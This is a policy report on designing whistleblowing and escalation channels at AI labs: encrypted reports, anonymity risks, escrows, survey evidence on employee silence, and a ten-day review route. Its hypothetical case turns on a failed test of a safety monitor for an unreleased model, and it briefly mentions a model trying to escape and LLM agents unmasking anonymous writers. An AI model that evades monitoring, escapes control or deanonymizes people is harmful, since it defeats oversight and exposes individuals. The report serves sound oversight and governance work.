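A report containing secret details still needs a reader who is allowed to see them, so a lab can clear named directors or outside experts in advance. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that staff with confidentiality agreements might fear breaking them when they talk to outside reviewers, and suggests that companies set explicit expectations about what to share. However, the lab chooses whom to clear. Clearance that covers only the projects that existed when the lab granted it may also exclude the new model that worries people most.

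In a two-stage report, the employee first writes a short summary that many people could safely read. In it, she describes the kind of danger she sees, how urgent it is, and what access a reviewer would need. She puts the details in a second part, encrypted so that only a cleared reviewer can open it. This suits a hotline run by an outside company, whose staff can pass on the encrypted part without reading it.

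Someone may dismiss the concern after reading only the summary, or never pass on the details. The 2025 complaint about Tulsi Gabbard began as a cautious one-page summary and took months to reach Congress. A lab could reduce this risk by automatically sending the details to the reviewer after a few days, whatever the first reader thinks of the summary.

For the most sensitive material, such as a working method for stealing model weights, the reviewer can study the evidence in a supervised reading room, on a computer with no outside connection, and leave without a copy. This makes the evidence difficult to steal, but it slows the review, and the reviewer can't easily run tests or consult a colleague. The supervisor shouldn't work for the team under review, because the supervisor can see what the reviewer reads.

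*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which is about checking whether countries keep their promises, describes a related idea. Staff would visit a secured building and give inspectors a high-level description and some leads to investigate, but no models, data or code.

Finally, a lawyer can act as a go-between. The employee tells her own lawyer everything, and the lawyer decides what to pass on, to whom, and whether to name her. The lawyer can also answer the recipient's follow-up questions, which isn't possible with an anonymous letter. But most lawyers can't judge whether a training change is dangerous, so they may leave out a detail an expert would need. And if the danger doesn't involve breaking the law, trade secret immunity may not cover what she tells the lawyer.

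For most concerns inside a lab, a pointer report to a recipient with clearance is probably the best choice because it is quick and creates no new copy of the secret. The slower methods are worth using when the recipient works outside the company or when even a short description would help an attacker.

### Who could have written it?

The anonymity set is the group of people who could have written an anonymous report, given what it says. A hotline can hide the sender's name, voice and internet address, but not the fact that the sender knew the details in the report. Berendt and Schiffner (2022), in *Whistleblower protection in the digital age*, call this problem "epistemic non-anonymisability." They also distinguish anonymity from confidentiality, in which someone knows the reporter's name and promises to protect it. That person can break the promise or give in to pressure.

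Suppose eight people know that a team skipped a safety test, and one of them reports it anonymously. A manager with no other information would give each of them a 1 in 8 chance of being the author.

Now suppose one of them is a known critic of the company's launches, and the manager thinks she is five times as likely to report as any of the others. She gets a weight of 5 and the other seven get 1 each, for a total of 12. The probability that she wrote the report is 5 in 12, or about 42%, and each colleague's probability falls to about 8%.

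On these numbers, a manager who blames the critic has a 7 in 12 chance of being wrong. The manager can still block her promotion on a hunch, so an outspoken employee may suffer for a report she didn't write. Staufer and colleagues also warn that a company could fire a whole department of five in retaliation, so being one of several suspects doesn't guarantee safety.

Access logs can shrink the group further. If the report quotes a figure from a results file, and the logs show that only the critic and two others opened that file, the probability that she is the reporter rises to 5 in 7, or about 71%. If only she opened it, the logs identify her even though the hotline is anonymous.

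Schiffner and Berendt (2022) list need-to-know rules, tracking and logging among the threats to a whistleblower's anonymity. These are ordinary security measures that a lab would be reckless to drop. But the more tightly a lab restricts access to a project, the fewer people could have written a report about it. An anonymous hotline therefore gives the least protection to the staff who see the most sensitive dangers.

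A lab can reduce the risk that access logs will expose a reporter without weakening its security. It can prohibit managers from searching the logs to identify a reporter, and require an independent director's approval for any search that might reveal one. It can also let more people see the documents that staff are likely to complain about. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with many of its employees, which helps because any of those readers could have spotted an error.

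These rules are harder to apply when the company says it is looking for a leaker, as OpenAI did when it asked three researchers to unlock their phones. A search for a newspaper's source can easily identify someone who wrote to the hotline. The lab would need to keep anything it learns about internal reports away from the people deciding on discipline.

### Can the wording give someone away?

Wording can identify people too. In the sink example, the company could infer from the phrase "our group meeting" that the author belongs to a group of about five people. If the report adds that the manager acted after the meeting, and only one person stayed behind, it identifies that person. A misspelling can also help identify the author if one employee often makes the same mistake.

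Software can identify writers by these habits. Staufer and colleagues found that a program could name the right author 98.81% of the time in a standard collection of movie reviews by 62 people. They then built a tool that removes or generalizes risky words and has a language model rephrase what is left. With their best settings, the program's accuracy fell to 31.22%, still far above the roughly 1.6% expected from random guessing. The rewriting also changes the meaning somewhat, which matters more for a technical report than for a movie review.

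AI has also made it cheap to identify people from the facts they mention. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, summarized the posts of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, removed direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent to identify the users. The agent correctly identified 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

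These users were easier to find than most, since they had all linked their profiles to LinkedIn and may not have cared much about anonymity. But a lab trying to identify a reporter would have a much easier task in another way, because it would be choosing among perhaps eight people and would have years of their messages to compare.

An investigator might identify someone by accident. *AgentDoxx* (2026) describes work by Ko and colleagues showing that language models can infer identities during seemingly harmless analysis, without being asked to. An HR officer who asks a chatbot to summarize a complaint could also get a guess about who wrote it.

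Removing names is therefore not enough. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) found in *A False Sense of Privacy* that current methods of cleaning text leave subtler clues that can identify people. But AI can also help the reporter. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built an agent that finds the features of a text that reveal its author, then uses them to guide a rewrite that makes the author harder to identify.

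An employee who pastes her report into a public chatbot to disguise her writing style may disclose the secret to another company. If she uses the lab's own chatbot, the lab may keep a record of her first draft. The lab could build a rewriting tool into its reporting form and delete the original text. A simpler option is a form with fixed fields for the model, the missing test and the location of the record. A pointer report in that format reveals very little of the author's writing style, though it still shows what she knew.

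### When the investigation gives her away

Even if nobody outside the channel reads a report, the recipient's response can expose the reporter. Suppose someone reports that a team skipped a test, and two days later an auditor asks the team for the test's records. The team will guess that somebody complained and can then consider who knew.

In *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, Richter and Kusner (2026) study an auditor who receives reports about several organizations, or several teams within one, and repeatedly chooses which to audit. They make the choice partly random, so that any audit might have happened without a report.

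A number, δ (delta), measures the protection. Adding or removing one report can change the probability of any set of audit decisions by at most δ. If δ is 0.1, watching the audits improves an organization's chance of correctly guessing whether someone filed a particular report by at most 5 percentage points.

But the same guarantee means that one report can raise the probability of an audit by at most 10 percentage points, which is far too little for a report about a serious danger.

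The simplest random method, in which the auditor sometimes picks a target at random and otherwise picks the one with the most reports, performs especially badly. With ten possible targets and a δ of 0.1, the auditor would choose the most-reported target no more than 20% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Richter and Kusner's own method adds random noise to a running count of reports. It works much better when one target has far more reports than the others, but a lab may receive only one report about a given danger.

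Routine checks are more practical for a lab. If auditors examine the test records for every model before release, requesting a particular model's records doesn't reveal that someone reported a problem with it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* applies the same idea to interviews by having every employee make a visit of the same length. The checks must be frequent, though, or auditors will have to either leave an urgent report until the next check or expose the reporter by acting sooner.

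### Waiting until others report

An employee may be willing to report a danger but not to be the only one who does. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, suggest giving the report to a trusted intermediary, called an information escrow, who forwards it only under conditions set in advance. The usual condition is a threshold, such as two reports about the same person. Because people file without knowing whether anyone else has, they can't copy an earlier report, which makes the reports more credible when they are forwarded together.

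Ayres and Unkovic focus mainly on sexual harassment but also discuss whistleblowing. They simulated professors who harass one to four students, using rough guesses about how victims would behave. In the simulation, an escrow with a threshold of two raised the chance that a harasser would be investigated from 27.3% to 31.2%. The escrow never released about 74% of the reports it held, and this rose to 97.1% with a threshold of three.

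The escrow also slightly helped professors with only one victim, because a few students who would have complained openly used the escrow instead. Ayres and Unkovic would therefore let anyone who has filed in escrow still pursue their complaint alone.

Callisto, an escrow for reports of sexual assault, used a threshold of two at 13 universities (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018, *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows*). Its users had to trust a single organization with their reports. Callisto later built a prototype that divides the work between servers, but Arun and colleagues found that one server learns who is filing, and that an attacker who breaks into the other can find out how many reports exist about a given person.

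In one escrow design, several independent organizations each hold a share of every report and of its author's identity. An attacker who compromises fewer than half of them learns nothing. Each reporter chooses a threshold, which is the size of the smallest group of matching reports in which theirs can be released. The escrow releases a group only when it meets the threshold of everyone in it. If three people file matching reports with thresholds of two, three and five, the escrow releases nothing. If a fourth then files a matching report with a threshold of three, the escrow releases every report except the one with a threshold of five.

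The authority that receives the reports also learns who wrote them, which discourages a suspect from filing a false report to find out whether anyone has complained about him. The organizations file meaningless reports at random times so that an attacker can't learn much from the timing of real ones. They want employees to register on joining a company, because registering just after an incident would look suspicious.

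### How many witnesses does an escrow need?

Suppose, for illustration, that eight people know about a danger. Each would report alone with probability 0.1, but would file with probability 0.4 in an escrow that releases reports only once three people have filed, because reporting with others is safer. Without the escrow, the probability of at least one report is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 0.57. With it, the probability that at least three people file is 0.68. In this example, the escrow is more likely to deliver a report, and the recipient gets at least three accounts instead of perhaps one.

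The result changes when there are fewer witnesses. The table uses the same probabilities and assumes that people are just as willing to file when the threshold is two.

| People who know | At least one report without an escrow | Release at a threshold of two | Release at a threshold of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

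If only two people know about a concern, an escrow with a threshold of three never releases their reports, even if both file one. A threshold of two also does slightly worse than no escrow in that case. On these figures, a threshold of three does better than no escrow only when at least seven people know. Fewer than seven people will know about many of the most sensitive concerns at a lab, and an employee often can't tell how many colleagues have noticed the same problem.

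These calculations assume that each person decides independently, but colleagues talk to one another and the same events frighten them all. Suppose that half the time everyone feels fairly safe and files with probability 0.7, and half the time a recent dismissal has scared them and the probability is 0.1. The average is still 0.4, but the chance of release with eight witnesses falls from 0.68 to 0.51. If willingness to report alone varies in the same proportion, the chance of at least one report without an escrow falls only from 0.57 to 0.48, so the escrow loses most of its advantage.

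An escrow also doesn't enlarge the group of people who could have filed. If the company learns that three of the eight witnesses filed, each witness has a 3 in 8 chance of being one of the reporters. The reporters are safer mainly because three people are harder to discredit than one, and punishing all three is more awkward.

### Using an escrow for AI concerns

The nonprofit Psst runs an escrow for tech workers, an online "safe" that it launched in January 2025, according to TIME. GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, reported that 55 employees used a test version in its first year. An employee can ask to speak to a lawyer immediately or only if someone else raises a similar concern. Psst encrypts the deposits, and only its legal team can decrypt them. The lawyers contact people with matching concerns separately and don't tell them who the others are.

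Psst matches deposits by company and area of work, and it leaves both unencrypted. This is much cruder than matching two complaints about the same professor. The Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* suggests "AI safety" as one issue type. At a large lab, that label could match a report about a skipped biology test with one about a poorly guarded server. A narrower label would produce better matches, but it would reveal more about the concern to anyone who can read the labels.

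Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab has built a prototype that keeps encrypted reports split among independent servers until enough matching reports arrive. It has also worked on ways for people to prove where they work without giving their names. Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes three methods. One checks that the reporter is connected to her employer's network while disguising the site she is visiting, which fits poorly with Psst's own advice to stay off work networks and devices. Another relies on LinkedIn having already verified her work email address, so she can use it from home.

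The legal risk of an outside escrow may matter more to a lab employee than the cryptography. It isn't clear that trade secret immunity would cover a file that no lawyer reads until someone else files a report. The employee would be safer depositing a general description and saving the technical details for a lawyer. A lab could remove much of this risk by authorizing an escrow itself and dividing the shares among, for example, an independent director, an outside law firm and an evaluator. Their reviewers could then open a pointer report on the lab's own systems once enough people had filed.

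Escrow is unsuitable for a danger that may cause harm next week, because the third witness might not file until after the model is out. Any escrow at a lab should let an employee release her own report immediately.

If only two people know the secret, the reporter should probably assume that her managers will guess who wrote the report. She may then be better off signing it. The recipient can ask her questions, and if the company later fires her, it will have a harder time claiming it didn't know she had complained.

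## What makes employees use a channel or avoid it?

Not knowing where to take a concern is the best supported of the usual explanations for employees' silence, followed by doubt about whether their evidence is good enough. Fear and a sense of futility probably matter a great deal in AI labs, but they are harder to measure. Loyalty seems to have a small effect, and there is hardly any evidence on the effect of holding equity.

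Most of the research covers government agencies and ordinary companies. Firms that sell hotlines collect much of the data on how channels perform. The main sources for the views of AI lab staff are journalists and one advocacy group.

### How many people stay silent?

*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) analyzed a 2010 survey of US federal employees. Of the 42,020 who responded (58% of those invited), 3,770 said that in the past year they had seen, or had direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activity in their agency.

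Nearly all of them also said what they did about it. About 48% reported the activity to someone who could act on it, such as a supervisor or an inspector general. Another 36% reported it to nobody, and 16% told only friends, family, coworkers or an unspecified "other."

Of the people who reported to someone who could act, 80% reported only inside their agency, 15% reported both inside and outside, and 5% reported only outside. These figures are better evidence than those on SEC award winners that people try internal routes, because the survey also reached people whose complaints never left the agency.

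The share who spoke up could easily be lower in an AI lab. Most of the problems in the survey involved waste, and only 4% involved tolerating a danger to public health or safety. An employee who sees her agency overpay a contractor can point to an invoice, but a lab researcher may have to argue that a model could cause harm next year. Federal staff are also harder to fire than lab employees.

People overestimate their own courage, so asking lab staff whether they would report a danger wouldn't reliably show what they would do. Dungan and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 9.4% of participants blew the whistle when they had the chance. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 26 samples totaling 18,781 people and found that the characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to what people said they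 would do than to what they did. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, criticized researchers for repeating this concern about intentions but doing little to test it since. Even so, when studies of actual reports and studies of intentions disagree, as they do about fear, the studies of actual reports deserve more weight.

### Do more reports mean more trouble?

If reports through a lab's internal channel double in a year, that could mean the lab has more problems or that more employees trust the channel.

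Stubben and Welch (2020) compared these explanations in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, using nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. If reports mainly reflected misconduct, companies with more reports should have later faced more lawsuits and government fines. Instead, they faced fewer, and the amounts were lower.

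*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 companies' internal reporting systems. Companies that used their systems one standard deviation more than average, a sizable difference, had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. The study also found no evidence that companies with busier internal systems had more complaints to regulators, which should reassure a lab that worries about encouraging complaints.

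Stubben and Welch can't show that the reports caused the difference, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. In the earlier version, companies with weaker governance used their systems less, which also fits that explanation. Still, the evidence suggests that a board would be wrong to treat a rising count of reports as bad news or a low count as good news.

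The total number of reports may not show whether employees are raising the concerns that matter most to an AI lab. About 55% of the reports concerned human resources, such as harassment or discrimination, and 8% concerned workplace safety. A lab could have a busy, trusted channel that never receives a report about a dangerous model, so its board needs a separate count of AI safety concerns.

### What does a normal channel look like?

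The largest set of benchmarks is NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2.37 million reports from 2025. NAVEX sells reporting systems, including the one Anthropic uses, and also supplied Stubben and Welch's data. Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC (2025), surveyed companies whether or not they used an outside provider, so its results are a useful check on the NAVEX data.

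| | NAVEX | ASIC |
|---|---|---|
| Who is included | 4,052 organizations with at least 10 reports in 2025 | 134 Australian companies, July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65 (median) | 0.22 (median) |
| Anonymous reports | 55% (median) | Over half (average, qualifying reports) |
| Investigated reports found at least partly correct | 44% (median) | 24% (average, qualifying reports) |
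| Time to close or investigate | 28 days (median) | 49 days (average) |

For a lab with 5,000 employees, the NAVEX median works out to about 83 reports a year and the ASIC median to 11. ASIC warns against comparing its figures directly with vendors' because definitions differ and the companies in its survey reported their own numbers. NAVEX's sample probably explains part of the gap, because it leaves out organizations with fewer than 10 reports, where people may be silent. In ASIC's Australian survey, 22% of companies had received no reports, including six with more than 2,500 employees.

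Reporting rates also depend on what organizations count. According to NAVEX, organizations that log emails and conversations with managers had a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees, while those that count only web and hotline reports had a median of 1.06. A lab could therefore double its rate by counting more kinds of reports, even if its employees were no more willing to speak up.

Safecall (2026), another vendor, found that 56% of cases were reported anonymously, close to the NAVEX figure. Companies confirmed half of the named reports but only 34% of the anonymous ones. Anonymous reporters may be wrong more often, but they are also harder to question. At the median organization, only 31% of them returned to the system after filing. This would be a serious problem for a technical concern at a lab, because the recipient will almost always have questions.

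The median time to close a case rose from 21 to 28 days in a year. Four weeks may be acceptable for an expenses complaint, but if the concern is about an AI model, the lab could release the model before it closes the case.

### Not knowing where to go

In the federal survey, people who saw wrongdoing were more likely to have reported it if they understood what their agency's inspector general and similar bodies do with reports. Some may have learned this by reporting, so the knowledge could be a result of reporting as well as a cause.

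The Australian figures don't have that weakness. Companies with a dedicated web page for reports received a median of 0.32 reports per 100 employees, compared with 0.05 at companies without one. The difference appeared in every size group. Among companies with at least 5,000 employees, the rates were 0.45 and 0.25. But companies that build such a page may also do other things to encourage reports. A page also captures complaints that might otherwise go to a manager and not be recorded. So the page itself probably explains only part of the difference.

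The limited evidence from AI labs points the same way. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading labs and concluded that a large share of them didn't know about or understand their company's internal system. Its summary gives no percentages or number of interviews, and AIWI had a stake in the result because it was campaigning for labs to publish their policies. The interviewees may also have been unusually worried about the subject, but there is no obvious reason why critics of a channel would be less likely than their colleagues to know it exists.

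Fear may explain why some employees don't know how to report concerns internally. One person in AIWI's anonymous survey said it felt uncomfortable to ask about the procedures. At least one former insider said managers would automatically learn if an employee took training on internal whistleblowing. If that is true, employees take a risk even by finding out how to report.

### Doubting the evidence

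Federal employees were also less likely to report a problem if they worried that they lacked proof or thought it might not be serious enough. Some of this hesitation is useful, since a researcher who checks her facts before accusing a colleague helps the person who receives the report.

Need-to-know rules make it harder for lab employees to confirm a concern before reporting it, because the proof may be in a file they aren't allowed to open. A researcher who notices that a test seems to have been skipped can't easily rule out that another team ran it. If she thinks she needs a complete case before using the channel, she may never use it, even though the recipient could settle the matter by checking the test records.

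According to a summary by Agility Visual, Detert and Edmondson (2011) identified five beliefs that keep employees from speaking up. One was that nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution. Another was that criticizing something in front of a boss's superiors makes the boss look bad. A researcher who holds both beliefs will hesitate to raise a concern if she doubts her evidence, and will hesitate to go above her manager even if the evidence is good.

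### Does fear keep people quiet?

In the survey, fear of reprisal predicted what federal employees said they would do, but not what they had done. This result is surprising and easy to overinterpret.

The survey measured fear after people had decided whether to report. Someone who reported a problem and suffered for it would probably be more afraid afterwards, which would hide any tendency for frightened people to keep quiet. Dungan and colleagues also tested 14 factors at once, so their analysis may have attributed part of fear's effect to other factors. One of these was how much people valued anonymity and protection from reprisal, which seems closely related to fear. Those who valued these protections more were less likely to have reported.

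It is also hard to tell how justified the fear of retaliation is. Companies confirmed only 16% of the retaliation complaints in the NAVEX data, far below the rate for complaints in general. Many of the complaints may have been mistaken, but retaliation is also hard to confirm. The company is often judging its own managers' motives, and a manager rarely writes down that he blocked a promotion because an employee reported a concern.

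Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that features of the situation might be the best predictors of retaliation. If so, an employee can judge her risk better by how her company treats people who speak up than by how tactfully she words her report.

In AIWI's survey, one AI insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." A policy against dismissal won't do much to reassure an employee who expects to miss out on interesting projects. The internal study of US nuclear regulators found similar worries about careers.

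A former xAI engineer sued the company, claiming that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about the safety and bias of its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. This is only an allegation, but it could still discourage former colleagues who read it from raising their own concerns.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

The case of Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, shows why an employee might keep quiet even if nobody can prove retaliation. She opposed the company's planned "adult mode," which would let ChatGPT produce erotica for verified adults. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. It told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult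 mode fired for sexual discrimination*. She called the allegation "absolutely false."

OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her dismissal was unrelated to her views on adult mode or any other issue she had raised. Thubron (2026) adds in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* that a company advisory council on well-being and AI had also asked OpenAI to reconsider the launch.

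Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired an employee within weeks of her objecting to a product and raising child-safety concerns. They argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, and that coworkers will take this as a warning.

The timing of her dismissal is suspicious, but it is weak evidence on its own. Executives often object to products, so almost any dismissal of an outspoken one will follow some objection. Her accuser was also raising a concern about someone more senior. If OpenAI had refused to act on a well-founded complaint because its target was a safety critic, it would have failed him and discouraged others from reporting powerful people.

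Beiermeister's colleagues can't see the evidence about why she was fired, but they still have to decide whether to object to the next risky launch. Suppose one of them thinks OpenAI is probably telling the truth about her firing but sees a one-in-five chance that she lost her job because of her objections. Keeping quiet could still seem sensible to him, since he would be the one to lose his job, while millions of users would share the benefit of a safer product. The three dismissals at OpenAI that fall gave staff another case to worry about and too little evidence to judge it.

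The published accounts of her case describe objections to a product decision but no formal report, so it doesn't test OpenAI's escalation channel. Employees may not distinguish between objecting and filing a report. If they think a vice president lost her job for disagreeing openly, a promise on a web form may not reassure them.

### Do employees think it's pointless?

People also stay quiet because they expect nothing to change. In *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Treviño (2010) conducted 89 interviews in two manufacturing and two R&D units of a high-tech multinational. Employees often blamed their immediate boss when they explained why speaking up seemed risky or futile, but they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often.

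An escalation channel is supposed to let employees raise concerns without going through their managers. If employees distrust the executives as well, a channel that sends reports to an executive may seem no better to them than telling their manager. At Anthropic, the default recipient is the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Meta plans to send reports to its Chief AI Officer.

The study covers one company, and its interviews record people's beliefs without measuring how often those beliefs stopped them. Research on going above a manager is also limited. *Being Bypassed*, an exploratory study of technology managers whose staff meet with the managers' bosses, describes academic work on such meetings as scarce.

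Employees at AI labs have kept talking even when they expected nothing to change. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, staff at several labs discussed the risks of AI in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. According to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, there were so many open letters and group chats that some employees joked that they could no longer keep count. The reporters spoke to a dozen employees, and six people described appeals to top executives for a pause.

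*Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (Detert, Burris and colleagues, 2013) studied 801 employees and their managers in 93 units of nine North American credit unions. Units did better when employees took problems and suggestions to the unit's leader, and worse when they took them to coworkers with little power to change anything. The researchers measured performance after the conversations, which makes it less likely that poor results caused the complaining. They can't rule it out, since a badly run unit may give its staff reasons to complain for years.

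A credit union isn't much like an AI lab. Group chats can also help an employee find out whether a worry is mistaken and whether anyone shares it, which helps with doubts about evidence. At the labs, the chats seem to have helped people organize appeals to executives. But if a worry stays in the chat, nobody has to investigate or answer it.

Coxon had the kind of concern that existing channels handle badly. He said AI models were developing far faster than companies could control them, and that incidents such as the Hugging Face hack had made him more worried. Anthropic's published channel wouldn't obviously have covered this concern, because he wasn't alleging that the company had broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. He called his decision to leave "mostly a gradual emotional thing" until something snapped. The report doesn't mention a formal complaint, and if he never made one, he may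 have judged correctly that using the channel would have done little to address his concern.

Within days, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. Staff were also appealing to executives privately that week, so it's impossible to say how much Coxon's publicity contributed to these responses. Some employees may still have concluded that a public resignation gets a faster answer than a private report.

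Two months later, many employees were still unhappy. Several people at leading AI companies told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared the companies would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down even when this was costly, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

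Both sides could be right, because executives can take a concern seriously and still do much less than worried staff want. Some employees may also never have heard about the measures that addressed their concerns.

Employees' accounts to reporters show that some staff see internal appeals as inadequate. They don't show how common that view is, because satisfied employees have less reason to contact a journalist and others may be too afraid to.

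### Loyalty and money

Federal employees who worried more about how a report would affect their colleagues and agency were somewhat less likely to have reported. Dungan and colleagues call this concern loyalty. Each extra point on their four-point scale lowered the odds of reporting by roughly a tenth, which would take a group's reporting rate from 57% to about 54%. The effect weakened and became statistically marginal once they accounted for how often the wrongdoing happened and what it cost.

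Even that small effect may reflect more than loyalty, because one survey question asked about damage to the employee's own relationships with coworkers. Reputation can matter in a similar way at AI labs. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the Times that people had long been scared of seeming too alarmist.

Concern for people outside the organization had the opposite effect, and the largest of any factor in the study. An extra point on a five-point scale raised the odds of reporting by 32%, enough to move the same group from 57% reporting to about 64%. Many people join AI safety teams because they worry about the public, so labs may have more potential reporters than most employers.

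The evidence on money is the weakest. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues. His case shows that some people will take that risk, but not how many others signed and kept quiet. In the federal survey, the importance people placed on bonuses, promotions and other job benefits didn't predict whether they had reported, but federal bonuses are tiny compared with the equity at a leading lab.

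OpenAI has since promised not to cancel vested equity, but a dismissed employee can still lose shares she hasn't yet earned, so equity makes retaliation more expensive for her. It also gives her a reason to avoid publicity that could hurt the company's value, and this reason may have grown as the labs moved toward going public, as Anthropic already has. A confidential internal report doesn't threaten the share price in the same way, so if employees trust the channel, equity could make them more likely to use it before going to the press.

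## How should a lab design the route from employee to decision-maker?

The route should get an employee an answer from someone who had no part in the decision she is worried about, before that decision takes effect. Her concern also has to reach a decision-maker even if someone along the route does nothing. No AI lab appears to have published a trial of such a design, so much of what follows is judgment based on what has worked or failed elsewhere.

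In a hypothetical case, an engineer's team at a large lab tested the monitor for an unreleased model (the software that watches the model for misbehavior), and the monitor failed. Executives will rely on the model's risk report when they approve the launch, but the report leaves out that test. The engineer's manager signed the report. She is one of eight people who know about the test, and the launch is ten days away.

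She may have found a cover-up, or she may have missed something, such as the team fixing the monitor and rerunning the test without telling her. Someone with access to the records could probably find out in a day or two.

### Why current deadlines would be too late

If the engineer reports the problem today, a 30-day update like the one OpenAI promises for misconduct would reach her about 20 days after the launch. The monthly notice that SB 53 requires would come about as late. A quarterly summary for the board would arrive in time only if it were due within the ten days before launch, about a one-in-nine chance. Even then, directors might learn only that a review was under way.

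The intake form should instead ask for the date after which an answer would be useless, and the lab should count back from there.

The deadline for answering a concern should sometimes be the start of internal use rather than the public launch. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on labs' internal use of models, points out that this use can carry serious risks of its own. If the engineer's colleagues will start using the model on Thursday, she needs an answer by Wednesday.

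### A ten-day route

| Day | What should happen | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An intake officer acknowledges the report, saves the records and notes the launch date | The system alerts a second officer |
| 2 | The officer checks for conflicts of interest and assigns a reviewer with clearance | A director on call assigns one |
| 3–5 | The reviewer checks the records and hears the team's explanation | The reviewer tells the decision-maker what is missing and why |
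| 6 | An executive with no part in the launch decides in writing | The file passes automatically to a board committee |
| 7 | The engineer can appeal to the committee | The decision stands |
| 9 | The committee answers an appeal or an overdue case | The launch waits, if the reviewer confirmed the main facts or couldn't get the records |
| 10 | Planned launch | |

The engineer files a pointer report that names the failed test and the risk report. The intake officer should save the test results and every draft of the risk report before anyone on the team hears of the complaint. If the failed test appears in the third draft but not the fourth, the editing history will probably show who removed it.

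The lab should check for conflicts of interest with a written rule, not by asking people whether they feel conflicted. Anyone who signed or approved the risk report, manages someone who did, or earns a bonus tied to the launch date should stay out of the case. Owning shares shouldn't be enough to exclude someone, because almost nobody would be left to handle the case.

A lab can clear about a dozen researchers in advance, so that at least one is free and has had nothing to do with the model. The reviewer should ask for all the model's monitoring tests, not just the one that failed. By day 5, though, the reviewer has to ask the manager for his side. The reviewer can truthfully say that the gap appears in the records, but the manager may still guess that one of the eight complained.

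Suppose the manager says he left the test out because the team had since changed the monitor, and he considered the result out of date. That is a reasonable belief, but nobody has tested the new monitor. The executive might put the old result back in the report and have the test rerun on the new monitor. The rerun could take two days, and the launch might still happen on time.

If the executive writes nothing, the system should send the file to the board committee at the end of day 6 without needing anyone's approval. He can tell the committee why he needs more time, but he shouldn't be able to keep the file while he asks.

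The harder decision is what happens to the launch if the committee is late too. Executives who want the launch can get their way by doing nothing if it goes ahead by default, but anyone with an unfounded complaint can delay a product if it stops by default. I would make the hold depend on the facts, as in the table. Labs can evidently hold a release when they want to. Anthropic's chief executive wrote on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

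The case should stay open after launch. Someone outside the manager's chain of command should check the engineer's pay, reviews and assignments for signs of retaliation after three, six and twelve months. If she reported anonymously, they should check all eight people, since a manager may punish the wrong one. OpenAI's early check after certain misconduct cases wouldn't catch a manager blocking a promotion the following spring.

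### What others have proposed

The most detailed public proposal is for a hypothetical lab. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government could safely run a single national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a dissent channel that has to resolve disputes, because one that only passes on objections does little to oblige leaders to respond. Like the nuclear regulator's process, her channel would use an expert panel and allow an appeal.

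She also suggests having a surrogate argue the dissenter's case so that the dissenter can stay anonymous. This would help the engineer a great deal, because a surrogate could meet the reviewer and get her answers the same day.

In an emergency, Hastings-Woodhouse would let even junior technical staff halt a training run through a designated contact. Extending the halt would require increasingly senior approval. For example, the person who requested the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and a credible threat would go to the board within several more hours. The board would have the final say on whether to resume.

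She concedes that someone could use this power to sabotage the project. Her milder alternative is to let staff request a pause and have the compliance or risk-monitoring team review the request quickly. A private lab would probably find that easier to accept. It would be enough for the engineer, who doesn't need to stop anything today, but it might be too slow for someone watching a model try to escape.

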